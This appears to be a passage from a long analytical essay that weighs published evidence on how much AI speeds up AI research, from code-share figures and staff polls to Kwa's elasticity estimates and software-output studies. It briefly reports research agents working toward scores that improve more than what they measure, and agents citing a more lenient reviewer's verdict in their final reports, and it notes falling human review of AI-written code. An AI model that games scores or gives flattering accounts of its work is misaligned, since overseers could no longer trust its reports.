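Forecasters have no independent trial of engineers inside AI companies, so they have to rely on what the companies publish about themselves. CSET says the evidence on automated AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases". Many of the published figures measure something easy to count, such as lines of code. A few come from tests of the judgement that research requires, and these are more relevant to a forecast but harder to interpret.

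### Lines of code

In October 2024 Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, said AI was generating more than a quarter of the company's new code, which engineers then reviewed. Google's figure has since risen to 75%. Anthropic's was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and was more than 80% in May 2026.

Anthropic's 80% figure is the share of lines added to its production code that it can trace to Claude. Its leaders have publicly given figures of 90% or more, but those include scripts and experimental code. The company considers 80% conservative because its tracing misses some of Claude's lines and other programs generate some of the rest. Google may count differently, so the gap between its 75% and Anthropic's 80% means little.

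The share of code written by AI can rise without saving anyone time. If a team still writes 1,000 lines a week by hand and adds 4,000 lines from AI, the AI's share is 80%. The share is also 80% if AI takes over 800 of the original 1,000 lines, but in that case the team produces no more code than before and has time for other things.

Anthropic's figure for output per person helps to tell these cases apart. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If exactly 80% of that code came from Claude, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times what an engineer merged in 2024, when people wrote nearly all the code. Anthropic's engineers now mostly direct and review Claude's work, so they are unlikely to be writing more by hand than before. Many of the untraced lines must therefore come from Claude or from other programs, as the company says.

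The essay gives two baselines for the eightfold rise. Near the start, Anthropic compares code per quarter with the years 2021-2025, and further down it compares code per day with 2024 alone. These baselines differ because output per engineer was flat from 2021 to 2024 and climbed during 2025. If output in 2025 averaged twice the earlier level, for example, the five-year average would be 1.2 times the 2024 level, and eight times that average would be 9.6 times the 2024 level. The rise is large either way, but 2024 is the better baseline for calculations because Anthropic states that version more precisely.

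Anthropic calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. It still considers the rise informative because the company doesn't reward staff for writing more lines. That removes one motive for padding, but engineers also take on less valuable work when code takes less effort to write. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that reduced one class of errors by a factor of 1,000. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years. Anthropic presents this as work that nobody would have done otherwise, which makes it a Cadillac task. The fixes were useful, but presumably the company didn't think they were worth four years of an engineer's time.

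Code quality matters too. Many of Anthropic's staff believe that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal to it by the middle of 2026. The company also had Claude review old code changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the claude.ai website. Human engineers had missed those bugs, so some of the extra output may be better checked than the smaller output of 2024.

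These shares describe companies that build coding AI and use it heavily. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Claude Code accounts for 4.5% of all public commits (saved sets of changes) on GitHub, where most software developers keep their code.

### Staff polls

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 employees from its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have without any AI, "on the kinds of projects they would have been working on regardless". Limiting the question to these projects should exclude most Cadillac tasks, and is better than asking people how much faster they feel.

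The answers are still guesses about a hypothetical month. Anthropic expected the true figure to be somewhat lower, because it thought many respondents hadn't considered the subtleties of the question and it knew of METR's finding that developers overestimate how much AI helps them. In METR's first trial, developers forecast that AI would make them about 1.32 times as fast. Afterwards they believed it had made them about 1.25 times as fast, but they had actually worked at 0.84 times their speed without AI. If Anthropic's staff overestimated in the same proportion as those developers did afterwards, 4x would become about 2.7x. But the trial involved other people and much weaker tools, so this only illustrates how large the error could be.

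METR was harsher about an earlier Anthropic survey, which the company cited in its February 2026 risk report. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of the sample size, the coarse questions, the way Anthropic framed them, and the known difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers.

The polls have since produced much larger numbers. October's 12x figure came from staff who used Anthropic's most capable internal model, and The Indian Express reports that it was double what staff had claimed for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. According to Infobae, METR discounted these answers because people gave them with little effort on Slack, a workplace chat service, and because an individual's gain doesn't translate directly into the company's. METR put the company's overall pace of progress at only about 2x. The rise from 4x to 12x between March and October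 probably reflects some real improvement, but it would be stronger evidence if Anthropic had asked the same people the same question each time.

### Tests with a fixed goal

Anthropic runs the same test on every model it releases. The model is given code that trains a small AI model and asked to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast.

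A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach 4x. Anthropic concludes that Claude went "from super helpful to superhuman in under a year" at this part of research. But 4x is a modest target, and the essay gives no figure for how far a good engineer would get in a month. The comparison shows that Claude achieves far more than a person does in a working day, but people might also be able to reach 52x with more time.

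Anthropic also warns against reading 52x as a speedup of its real training runs. The result depends on how inefficient the starting code is, and engineers have already spent years optimising the code that trains Claude. The figure is useful for comparing models, because the starting code and the checks stay the same. Few other company figures allow such a clean comparison over time, but this one covers only a very narrow task.

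A second test was closer to a research project. Anthropic gave a group of Claude agents the open AI safety problem of whether a weaker model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The company scored results on a scale where 0% was the weak model's own performance and 100% was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers reached about 23% in roughly a week. The agents reached 97% after 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing.

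The agents proposed their own hypotheses and designed every experiment, which the training-code test doesn't require. But they had far more hours than the two researchers, perhaps ten times as many if the researchers worked ordinary weeks. People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, so the agents could always find out whether an idea had worked. The winning method didn't transfer cleanly to models as large as the ones Anthropic sells. This is a common risk when a researcher, human or AI, works towards a score, because the score can improve by more than the thing it was supposed to measure.

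### Choosing the next step

Most research has no such score, and the researcher has to decide what to try next without knowing how it will turn out. To test Claude models on this kind of decision, Anthropic went through sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers had used Claude Code on open-ended problems, such as finding out why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had made a choice that sent the session off course for a while. It then showed various Claude models the work up to that moment and asked them to propose a next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session had ended, judged whether the model's proposal or the researcher's choice was better.

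Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time. By April 2026, Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time.

Anthropic's test does not show that Mythos Preview has better research judgement than Anthropic's researchers, because it included only moments at which the researcher had chosen badly. An ordinary club player given 129 chess positions in which a grandmaster blundered would often find a better move, since many sensible moves in those positions are better, but would still lose nearly every game against the grandmaster. Anthropic acknowledges that its test "isn't a like-for-like comparison" and uses the human choice only as a yardstick for comparing models.

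The company also ran the test on 127 moments at which the researcher's next move had been strong. There the judge preferred the models' proposals only about 20% of the time. If a share $p$ of all decisions resembles the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves, the model's overall rate of beating the researcher is roughly

$$0.64\,p + 0.20\,(1-p).$$

If researchers take a detour at one decision in ten, the model does better than they do at about 24% of decisions. That share would pass 50% only if more than two thirds of all decisions were detours. This estimate is crude, partly because many real decisions are neither clear mistakes nor clearly strong, but it shows how much the headline figure depends on which moments were chosen.

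The judge knows how the researcher's choice turned out, which distorts both results. At a detour, the judge knows that the choice went badly, but nobody tried the model's proposal, which might have gone badly too. This favors the model, so the 64% is probably too high. At a strong move, the judge knows that the researcher's choice worked, which favors the researcher, so the 20% is probably too low.

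Both models faced the same moments, so the way those moments were selected can't explain the improvement from 51% to 64%. With 129 moments, chance could shift each percentage by about eight points, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain. The test is therefore moderate evidence that Claude's judgement improved over those months, but very little evidence about whether it has caught up with people's.

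### How much of the work Claude leads

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic published a broader measure, the R&D Automation Index, which covers all its AI research and development. It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI is fully autonomous. At AL3 AI "collaborates", doing large pieces of a task under close human direction. At AL4 it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February to 26% in August, and that more than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above. The 90% includes the 26%, so about two thirds of the work was at AL3.

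Anthropic found no area in which Claude had reached AL5. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, reaching AL5 requires an AI to notice a problem, decide what to do, develop and test a solution, and put it into use, all without human involvement.

The share of tasks above a threshold can jump when the underlying change is small, so a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months may be less dramatic than it looks. Suppose Claude does 45% of the work on each of 100 tasks in February and 55% in August, and counts as leading a task once it does more than half. The share of tasks it leads goes from zero to 100%, although its contribution grew by only ten percentage points. Anthropic's real tasks surely vary more, which would make the jump smaller. The index could also rise slowly while Claude was improving quickly, if the remaining tasks were far from the threshold.

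The index also doesn't measure speed. Even if the 26% had once taken 26% of the staff's time and now took none, that alone would make the staff only $1/0.74$, or 1.35, times as fast at their old work. They also save time on the tasks where Claude collaborates, but the label doesn't show how much.

Anthropic compiled the index from Slack messages and other internal documents and used its own Claude models to rate the work. A model may rate a similar model's work too generously. The ratings also cover only what people wrote down, and a job handed to Claude leaves a longer written record than a problem an engineer thinks through alone. If these errors stay constant, the trend is still informative. But a change in the rating model or in what staff write about could produce a trend by itself. So could a change in the work, because Claude's share rises if it takes on many small jobs that nobody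 did before, even if people still lead all the old ones. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI's work and the lack of a standard method. Until outsiders rate a sample of the same records, the 26% is best taken as Anthropic's rough description of how its work is changing.

### OpenAI's research intern

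In the autumn of 2025, OpenAI announced that it wanted an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September 2026 it said it had met that goal. OpenAI defines the intern as a system that people can direct to do clearly specified research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Under this definition, people still make the hardest decisions, because they set the research priorities and judge which results to pursue. The definition also doesn't specify how often the system must succeed or how much help it may have. OpenAI reports that, over the previous six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the *successful* tasks of four to eight hours. Those tasks are much shorter than the few days in the definition, and OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex. The claim can still be true, since human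 interns also need help, but an agent could meet the milestone with a researcher checking on it several times a day.

The intervention rate is a poor measure of the human time involved, because a one-line correction and an hour of debugging each count as an intervention. OpenAI used an AI classifier to decide which tasks had succeeded and left out those with uncertain outcomes. Research tasks often have uncertain outcomes, so the published success rates probably describe the clearer and easier part of the work.

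OpenAI's other figures mostly concern how much its staff use the agents. By mid-August, the median member of its research organisation used more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, or about $150,000 over a working year. A tenth of members used more than $7,000 worth a day. Agents worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work, whereas before June they had worked less time than the staff. A company wouldn't permit this much use of scarce computing power if it thought the agents were useless. But these figures measure what goes into the work, so an agent that spends eight hours on a dead end adds as much to the total as one that spends eight hours finding an improvement.

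The number of experiments per researcher also reached a record in August, but OpenAI points out that its computing power had grown too, so some of the increase would have happened without agents. Better evidence that agents saved work comes from the internal channel where researchers ask other teams for technical help. Posts there fell during 2026, and as far as OpenAI knows, the questions didn't move to another channel staffed by people. One team stopped holding help sessions altogether. This suggests that agents removed a real but modest obstacle.

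OpenAI also sorted the agents' output by type of work. Writing code dominated in January, and by August technical help and monitoring experiments had grown substantially. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction. But OpenAI measured output by the amount of text, and a decision to drop a project takes one sentence, while the code for it may take thousands of lines. Agents could therefore be contributing a good deal to planning even though these figures don't show it.

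### Two research questions from start to finish

The most informative outside check so far is the project Narayanan described in his July keynote. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas a language model can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data reaching a certain kind of model no longer resembles the data it was built for.

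For each question, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 for model use, and a separate budget for experiments. The original authors then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

The agents did all the engineering. They searched the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired their own computing environment, including four rented machines that kept crashing because of a missing directory. People had to fix one bug in the software that ran the agents, and they also extended the deadline by a day and asked for a more readable draft. Before the experiment, the team had asked twelve expert collaborators to predict, among other things, whether the agents would get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. Nine of the eleven who answered that question wrongly expected that they would.

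Both papers failed as research. The authors gave them a 2 and a 1 on a scale from 1 to 6. The agents began with sensible hypotheses, similar to the authors' own early ideas, but dropped the ambitious ones after quick tests on small or artificial datasets. The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few signals inside the model, found they didn't work and concluded no such signal would. Its grader called that conclusion "a huge leap".

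Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. Each could send drafts to an AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance and raised many of the same objections as the human graders. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, but didn't rethink their approach. One outside reviewing tool judged early drafts more leniently, and both agents cited its verdict in their final reports.

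This result calls for caution because two papers are a tiny sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written them and may have preferred their own way of answering the question. Conference reviewing is also very inconsistent. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, it found that a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. But both graders were confident here, and the agents' own reviewer agreed with them, so these were not borderline cases. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Codex software, and saw nearly all the same failures. They plan further runs with newer models, which may well do better.

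This outcome seems to contradict Anthropic's report that Claude succeeded in 76% of sessions on the most open-ended tasks in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. A Claude model judged those successes, which explains part of the difference. The more important reason is that a task Anthropic calls "open-ended" can still have a clear sign of success. In Anthropic's example, an upgrade was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, and Claude found the faulty setting in about two hours, when people would normally have needed two or three days. The engineer didn't know the cause in advance, but everyone could see when the crashes stopped. The agents in the NeurIPS experiment had no such signal and had to decide for themselves whether a negative result was convincing or just due to a weak test.

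How far this should slow a forecast depends on how much AI progress comes from questions of the second kind, which Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If most progress comes from improving well-defined measures, as Favaro and Clark argue, agents can contribute a great deal while still failing at NeurIPS papers. METR's autumn study of Anthropic, which covered newer and unreleased models, found something in between. Staff said that research there advanced mainly with AI as an assistant, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. According to ETV Bharat, McCandlish said one of the study's conclusions was that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to training a model by itself. He also promised that Anthropic would publish its own analysis of its pace.

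### A checklist for the next figure

Companies will go on publishing such numbers, and a reader can check a new one as follows.

- Volume or value: Lines of code, money spent and hours of agent time are all volume. So is the number of agents at work, which Business Today puts at about 30,000 at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform in August. To measure value, somebody has to judge whether the result was worth having, as the NeurIPS authors did.
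- Self-rated or outside-rated: Look for who decided what counts as success, and whether that was a person or a model from the same company. With an outside rater, also look for who controlled the published text. METR let Anthropic redact its November report, but kept the right to disclose that it had done so and whether the findings depended on what was missing. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss.
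- Fixed or changing tasks: When the task stays the same, as in Anthropic's training-code test, a higher score means a better model. When people choose new tasks as AI improves, the number can rise because the work has changed. Fixed tasks have the opposite weakness, since a company may get better at its own test without getting better at much else.
- Who benefits: Anthropic and OpenAI sell the coding agents whose use they report, and OpenAI was marking its own work against a deadline it had announced. Sceptics have interests too. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped to run the NeurIPS experiment, are known for arguing that AI is a normal technology, and the agents' failure suits that argument. They made it easier for others to check them by collecting predictions beforehand and releasing the graders' reviews. Anthropic could do the same for its 129 detours by letting outside researchers choose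 the moments and judge the answers.

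## Estimating research output from code output

Suppose a researcher spends half her week writing code and the other half on everything else, such as planning experiments and interpreting the results. AI makes her eight times as fast at coding, and she goes on doing both kinds of work in the old proportions. Last year's week of work now takes her $0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.5625$ of a week, so she gets through 1.78 times as much. Even if AI wrote all her code instantly, the rest would still take half a week, and her output would only double. Amdahl's law puts this limit into a formula. If a share $s$ of the work becomes $g$ times as fast, the whole becomes

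$$\frac{1}{(1-s) + s/g}$$

times as fast, which is always less than $1/(1-s)$.

The law also limits how much code she writes. If the ratio of code to other work stays fixed, she can't produce more than twice as much code, because she can't do more than twice as much of the other work. Yet Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in code merged per person. Unless coding used to take at least seven eighths of everyone's time, people there must have changed their mix of work. The effect on research then depends on how much extra code helps when the other work hasn't grown as much.

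### Why people change the mix

Eva, the researcher with the dashboards, doubled the hours she spent on them once AI made them quick to build. Real engineers behave similarly. Some developers in the second trial told METR that they attempted different types of task when they had agents, choosing ones that suited the AI. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (2026), a case study of engineers' spending on coding agents, asked users what the agent's main value was. Of 74 substantive answers, 31% named speed on usual tasks and 30% named work in unfamiliar code, fields or technologies. Another 24% described exploring or attempting a wider range of tasks, and one person wrote, "I can try things that I was scared to try."

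The value of such extra work depends on how well it can replace the work that AI hasn't sped up. The elasticity of substitution measures this as the percentage by which the ratio of code to other work rises when the time needed to produce a unit of code falls by 1% relative to that for other work. At an elasticity of zero, the case Amdahl's law describes, the ratio never changes, because extra code is useless without more of the other work, as a left shoe is without a right one. At one, the researcher keeps the same split of hours, and the whole speedup goes into producing more code. Above one, she moves hours into coding, because more code can make up for less of everything else. Below one, she soon has all the code she can use and moves hours out of coding.

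In AI research, code can partly replace thought. A researcher who can get code written quickly can run twenty versions of an experiment instead of thinking hard about which one to try. But somebody still has to decide whether the winning version is a real improvement, and more code doesn't help much with that.

### Kwa's estimate for Anthropic

In a note of July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out researcher uplift at Anthropic from the eightfold rise alone. He started with an elasticity of one, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case. If coding took a share $s$ of researchers' time before AI, code output rises by a factor $M$ and other work stays the same, then

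$$\text{researcher uplift} = M^{s}.$$

Kwa took $s$ to be 0.5, so an eightfold rise in code output multiplies research output by $8^{0.5}$, or 2.83. This is equivalent to a 41% increase in research output for each of the three doublings of code. The calculation assumes that AI helps only with code.

Nobody knows that the elasticity is one, so Kwa repeated the calculation for other values. Let $\sigma$ be the elasticity, $g$ the coding uplift and $U$ the researcher uplift. If researchers divide their time as well as possible, then

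$$U = \left((1-s) + s\,g^{\,\sigma-1}\right)^{1/(\sigma-1)}, \qquad M = g^{\,\sigma}\,U^{\,1-\sigma}.$$

The left-hand equation is Cunningham's formula for uplift in value. The right-hand equation follows from it because code output is coding speed multiplied by the hours spent coding. With $M = 8$ and $s = 0.5$, each value of the elasticity determines both the coding uplift and the researcher uplift.

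| Elasticity | Coding uplift needed | Share of time now spent coding | Researcher uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | About 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23.3x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

Between elasticities of 0.5 and 2, the coding uplift varies by a factor of five, but the researcher uplift stays within 3% of 2.83x, because researchers who code faster have less use for extra code and the two effects nearly cancel. At the low end, researchers code extremely fast but soon run out of uses for code, so they gain by spending the saved hours on other work. At the high end, they code only about five times as fast, but each extra line is worth more to them, so they spend most of their time coding.

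They cancel so closely partly by luck. Near an elasticity of one, the estimate is least sensitive when code output has risen by a factor of $e^2$, or about 7.4, which is close to eight. At a twentyfold rise, the same formulas give estimates from 3.4x to 6.0x for elasticities between 0.5 and 2. The method will therefore become less precise if Anthropic's code output keeps growing.

Even so, code output is a better starting point than coding uplift. If a perfect trial had shown that Anthropic's researchers write code eight times as fast, their researcher uplift could be from 2.2x to 4.5x over that range of elasticities. The amount of code they choose to write provides extra information because it reflects how useful they find additional code.

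The table also helps rule out some elasticities. At zero, an eightfold rise is impossible. At 0.3, Anthropic's staff would have to write code more than a hundred times as fast as before and spend less than two hours a week on it, which Kwa finds implausible. He concludes that the elasticity is at least 0.5. Anthropic could narrow it down further by publishing how its researchers divide their time now and how they did before AI.

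### Important code may speed up less

The calculation so far treats all code alike. AI probably helps more with a plotting script, where a mistake does little harm, than with the code for a large training run, where a mistake can waste weeks of computing. Kwa therefore split coding into low-stakes and high-stakes work. He assumed that one kind can't easily replace the other (an elasticity of substitution of 0.5) and that the speedup on high-stakes code is the cube root of the speedup on low-stakes code, so a 27x speedup on low-stakes code would mean a 3x speedup on high-stakes code.

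If low-stakes code took half of all coding time before AI, an eightfold rise in total lines requires a speedup of 22.6x on low-stakes code and 2.8x on high-stakes code, which gives a researcher uplift of 2.49x. The uplift is 2.66x if low-stakes code took 30% of coding time and 2.33x if it took 90%. Kwa thinks a share below 30% or above 90% is implausible.

The range from 2.33x to 2.66x is less precise than it looks. Changing the elasticity between the two kinds of code can move the estimate by 11% at one end of the range and 17% at the other, and the cube root is a guess. Still, the line count does overstate the gain when the extra lines are mostly the less important ones.

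### How much of the increase is real

The bigger doubts are about the eightfold increase in code, because AI may use more lines than a person to do the same thing. In METR's first trial, ten developers completed tasks both with and without AI, and their finished changes added between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines with it. Kwa calls the central figure of 1.83 "sketchy". If it held at Anthropic, the real increase in code would be about 4.4 times, and the version with low-stakes and high-stakes code would give a researcher uplift of 1.84x to 2.08x.

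Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two. Code per person at Anthropic was 2.5 times the baseline at the end of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second. AI already wrote most of the code at the start of that climb, so a switch from human code to wordier AI code can't account for most of the later growth. But he adds that people who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, and unread code can grow longer still. Anthropic could test this easily by having an AI delete as many lines as possible from samples of old human code and new AI code, without changing what the code does, and comparing how much is left.

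Some of the new code probably comes from Cadillac tasks, which nobody would have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include building a web page for watching agents run and redoing all of a project's statistics for one sanity check. Redwood Research had already guessed that engineers would gain less than 2x even if AI wrote 90% of a company's code, because AI makes it easy to generate code of very low value. A reader objected that good companies hold developers responsible for what they merge, so the quality of merged code would have had to fall a long way for this to be true. The objection is fair for bad code, but well-made code can also have little value, as with a dashboard that nobody needed.

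Such code must have some minimum value if people spend their time sensibly. Kwa writes that most of his colleagues get less than a 25-fold speedup on these tasks. Someone who spends an hour making what would have taken 25 hours by hand could have spent that hour writing important code by hand. She must therefore think the result is worth at least one hour of that work, which is 4% of the value of 25 hours. If half of Anthropic's new code were worth only 4% as much as ordinary code, the eightfold rise would shrink to a little over fourfold.

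People may spend too much time coding with AI, though, because it can be fun. Suppose the elasticity is one, so the best split is still half coding and half other work, but a researcher spends three quarters of her time coding with AI agents because she enjoys it. If she codes 5.3 times as fast for 1.5 times as many hours, she produces eight times as much code. But she does only half as much of everything else, so her research output rises by $\sqrt{8 \times 0.5}$, or 2x. An estimate based only on her code would be $\sqrt{8}$, or 2.83x. Kwa expects this error to grow as AI gets faster.

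The coding share matters as much as any of this. Kwa's 0.5 is roughly the middle of what people told him they found reasonable, not a measurement. With a share of 0.3, the estimate is $8^{0.3}$, or about 1.87x, and any share below one third puts it under 2x. The next table combines different shares with different views of how much of the increase is real. The middle column of factors uses 4.4 for longer code, and the last uses a figure that Kwa's colleague Nate Rush suggested.

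| Time spent coding before AI | Code really up 8 times | 4.4 times | 2.5 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9x | 1.6x | 1.3x |
| 50% | 2.8x | 2.1x | 1.6x |
| 70% | 4.3x | 2.8x | 1.9x |

Rush supposed that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as it needs to be and that about half of it might have very little value. That would leave roughly 2.5 times as much real code, and then, he wrote, "the argument falls apart". He agreed that a researcher uplift of 2x was plausible, but thought Kwa had changed his mind too much because of a single measure. Others at METR also disagreed with Kwa, who presented the conclusion as his own opinion. Kwa had Claude check the mathematics but did not have another person check it.

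All these figures are too low because they omit the help AI gives researchers in reading papers, analysing data and drafting reports. If AI made the other half of the work 1.3 times as fast, the basic estimate would rise from 2.83x to 3.22x, and Rush's 1.6x to about 1.8x.

Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5x, and he thinks the true figure is probably over 2x. The table supports a figure closer to 2x, because most known errors in a line count make it too high, but the margin is wide on both sides. Greenblatt's private estimate of 1.7x for AI research labour in August falls within that margin.

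### What happened to finished software

Kwa's formula gives a theoretical estimate of research value from code output. Ordinary software companies offer a partial check, because outsiders can follow their code through later stages and measure how much of the increase in output remains.

He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, studied 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a developer submits for review before it is merged into the main code. By April 2026, an active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, 2.09 times the early 2025 baseline of 21.2.

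AI didn't necessarily cause all of that rise. The researchers also compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, adjusting for company-wide changes each month, which gave their main estimate of 1.46x. Nobody assigned the tools at random, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain. The company paid for unlimited AI use and had a lot of new code, and He and colleagues consider their figures an upper bound for the industry rather than an average.

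The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, so the developers don't seem to have reached the target by cutting their work into smaller pieces. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the gain. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI, and the estimated effect reached 2x only after nine months of use, so a short trial would have missed most of the gain.

Code review became the bottleneck. The company's total pull requests rose 3.1 times, partly because it had more developers, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5 times. If each reviewer had kept the same workload and each change had still needed the same human attention, the company could have handled only about half of the new volume. It shifted much of the reviewing to software. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from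 a person fell from 39% to 21%. The share that received automated review rose from about 19% to 84%.

The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, so there is no sign of a sudden drop in quality. But code that is hard to maintain can take years to cause trouble, which this measure would miss. Extra maintenance work may therefore offset part of the 1.46x later.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) matched more than 100,000 GitHub developers who had adopted AI tools to similarly active developers from a year earlier. They estimated the combined effect of three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work alone.

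| Stage | Output after adopting the tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3x |
| Files changed | 3.9x |
| Commits | 2.8x |
| Pull requests | 2.5x |
| Projects worked on | 1.5x |
| Releases | 1.3x |

Commits rose by 180% (2.8x) and releases by only 30% (1.3x). Kwa's basic formula, applied to the lines of code, would have predicted that valuable output would rise by $\sqrt{17.3}$, or 4.2x, which is more than the rise in commits and far more than the rise in releases.

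The comparison is unfair to the formula in several ways. The table averages percentage changes across developers, so people who previously wrote very little can greatly raise the figure for lines. The release figure leaves out agents that work alone, because they can't publish releases. Releases are also a loose measure of output. According to *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026), several coding-agent tools publish a release for every 7 to 14 commits, while the code editor VS Code publishes one for every 421. A team that releases once a month will show no increase even if each release contains twice as much.

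Data on how much people use the software is harder to dismiss. New iPhone app releases rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but Demirer and colleagues found no increase in total use of new apps during their first three months. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79% to 86%. Either the extra apps were worse, or people had no time to discover them. Coding activity has kept rising since then. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026) counts 16.5 million public commits credited to AI tools in September 2026, almost 20 times as many as a year earlier, but does not treat this as proof of more usable software.

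### Two very different elasticities

Demirer and colleagues also estimated an elasticity of substitution of 0.25. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. By their estimates, even an unlimited supply of code would raise output at the next stage by only 59% if people put in no more effort there.

This is below Kwa's minimum of 0.5, but the two numbers describe different situations. In Kwa's model, an elasticity of 0.25 would mean that Anthropic's staff write code about 270 times as fast as before and spend 1.5% of their time on it. That model lets researchers move their hours to wherever they are most useful, while Demirer and colleagues hold human effort at every stage fixed. The 0.25 also comes only from autocomplete, which just suggests lines as a developer types. When Demirer and colleagues used it to predict the effect of agents that work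 alongside a developer, the real gains in files, commits and pull requests were much larger. They think this is because agents also help with those later stages.

Kwa's figure has a weakness too, because it assumes researchers chose their mix of work well. If Anthropic's staff write more code than is useful, the true elasticity could be below 0.5, and the eightfold rise would be a sign of waste. Evidence on how they spend their hours would also help here, but judging whether those hours were well spent requires knowing what the code was for.

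### What carries over to AI laboratories

At Anthropic too, the gain from AI very probably shrinks between lines of code and finished work. Anthropic's eightfold figure is for lines of code, where Demirer and colleagues found by far the largest effect. It also covers everyone who contributes code, including people who build products. Kwa acknowledges that if the speedup went mainly to jobs outside research, research would have gained less than he calculates.

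Reviewers are under similar pressure at Anthropic, which reported that human review had become a bottleneck. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the public code of 224 organisations, most of them prominent AI developers. People reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI, and the rate was typically 8 percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared after adjustment for who had submitted the code, so AI may not have caused it. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. *On Autopilot?* (2026) also reports that most pull requests made by a person with AI in open-source projects close without an explicit review.

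Checking takes time even when a company automates the formal review. In the case study of engineers' spending, 18% of those who described problems with agents mentioned the time needed to verify the agents' output, which sometimes exceeded the time saved. An AI laboratory can skip some of this checking for experimental code that it will use only once, but not when an error would make a useless idea look like a breakthrough.

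The last stages of the software chain, such as polishing an app, publishing it and getting strangers to notice it, matter much less in a laboratory. A team only needs to learn something new from an experiment, and a researcher can use a script an hour after an agent writes it. Research code is also fairly new, and the company that He and colleagues studied gained about 44% in code projects started since 2022, compared with a statistically uncertain 12% in older ones. Laboratories also have stronger models and use them earlier than their customers do. The 1.3x for releases is therefore probably too low for research at an AI company.

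In research, the stage that corresponds to finding users is judgement, which involves choosing an experiment worth running and interpreting its result. The agents that failed the NeurIPS test ran hundreds of experiments and still gave up on good ideas too early, so they would not have passed by writing more code. If judgement takes half of a researcher's time and AI can't help with it, extra code will eventually add little to research output.

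That limit changes as AI improves. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research tasks as complements, with an elasticity of substitution below one, but assumes that better AI shrinks the share people must do. Under Amdahl's law, research can speed up at most twofold while people must do half of the work, and at most tenfold once they must do only a tenth. An AI that learned to judge experiments reliably could therefore raise research output a great deal without writing more code.

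## Testing whether more research output speeds up AI progress

A researcher with an idea for a better AI model usually has to train some models to find out whether it works. An AI agent may write the training code in an afternoon, but the training still takes as many chips and as many days. If her company has no spare chips, a second good idea has to wait. Doubling what researchers can do therefore less than doubles the pace of AI progress, unless computing power grows too.

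These experiments use most of the computing power for research. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an Epoch AI estimate that OpenAI used only 10% of its research and development computing power in 2024 for final training runs. The other 90% went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a public model. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) says a shortage of training data could also slow progress.

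### Greenblatt's rule for labour and computing power

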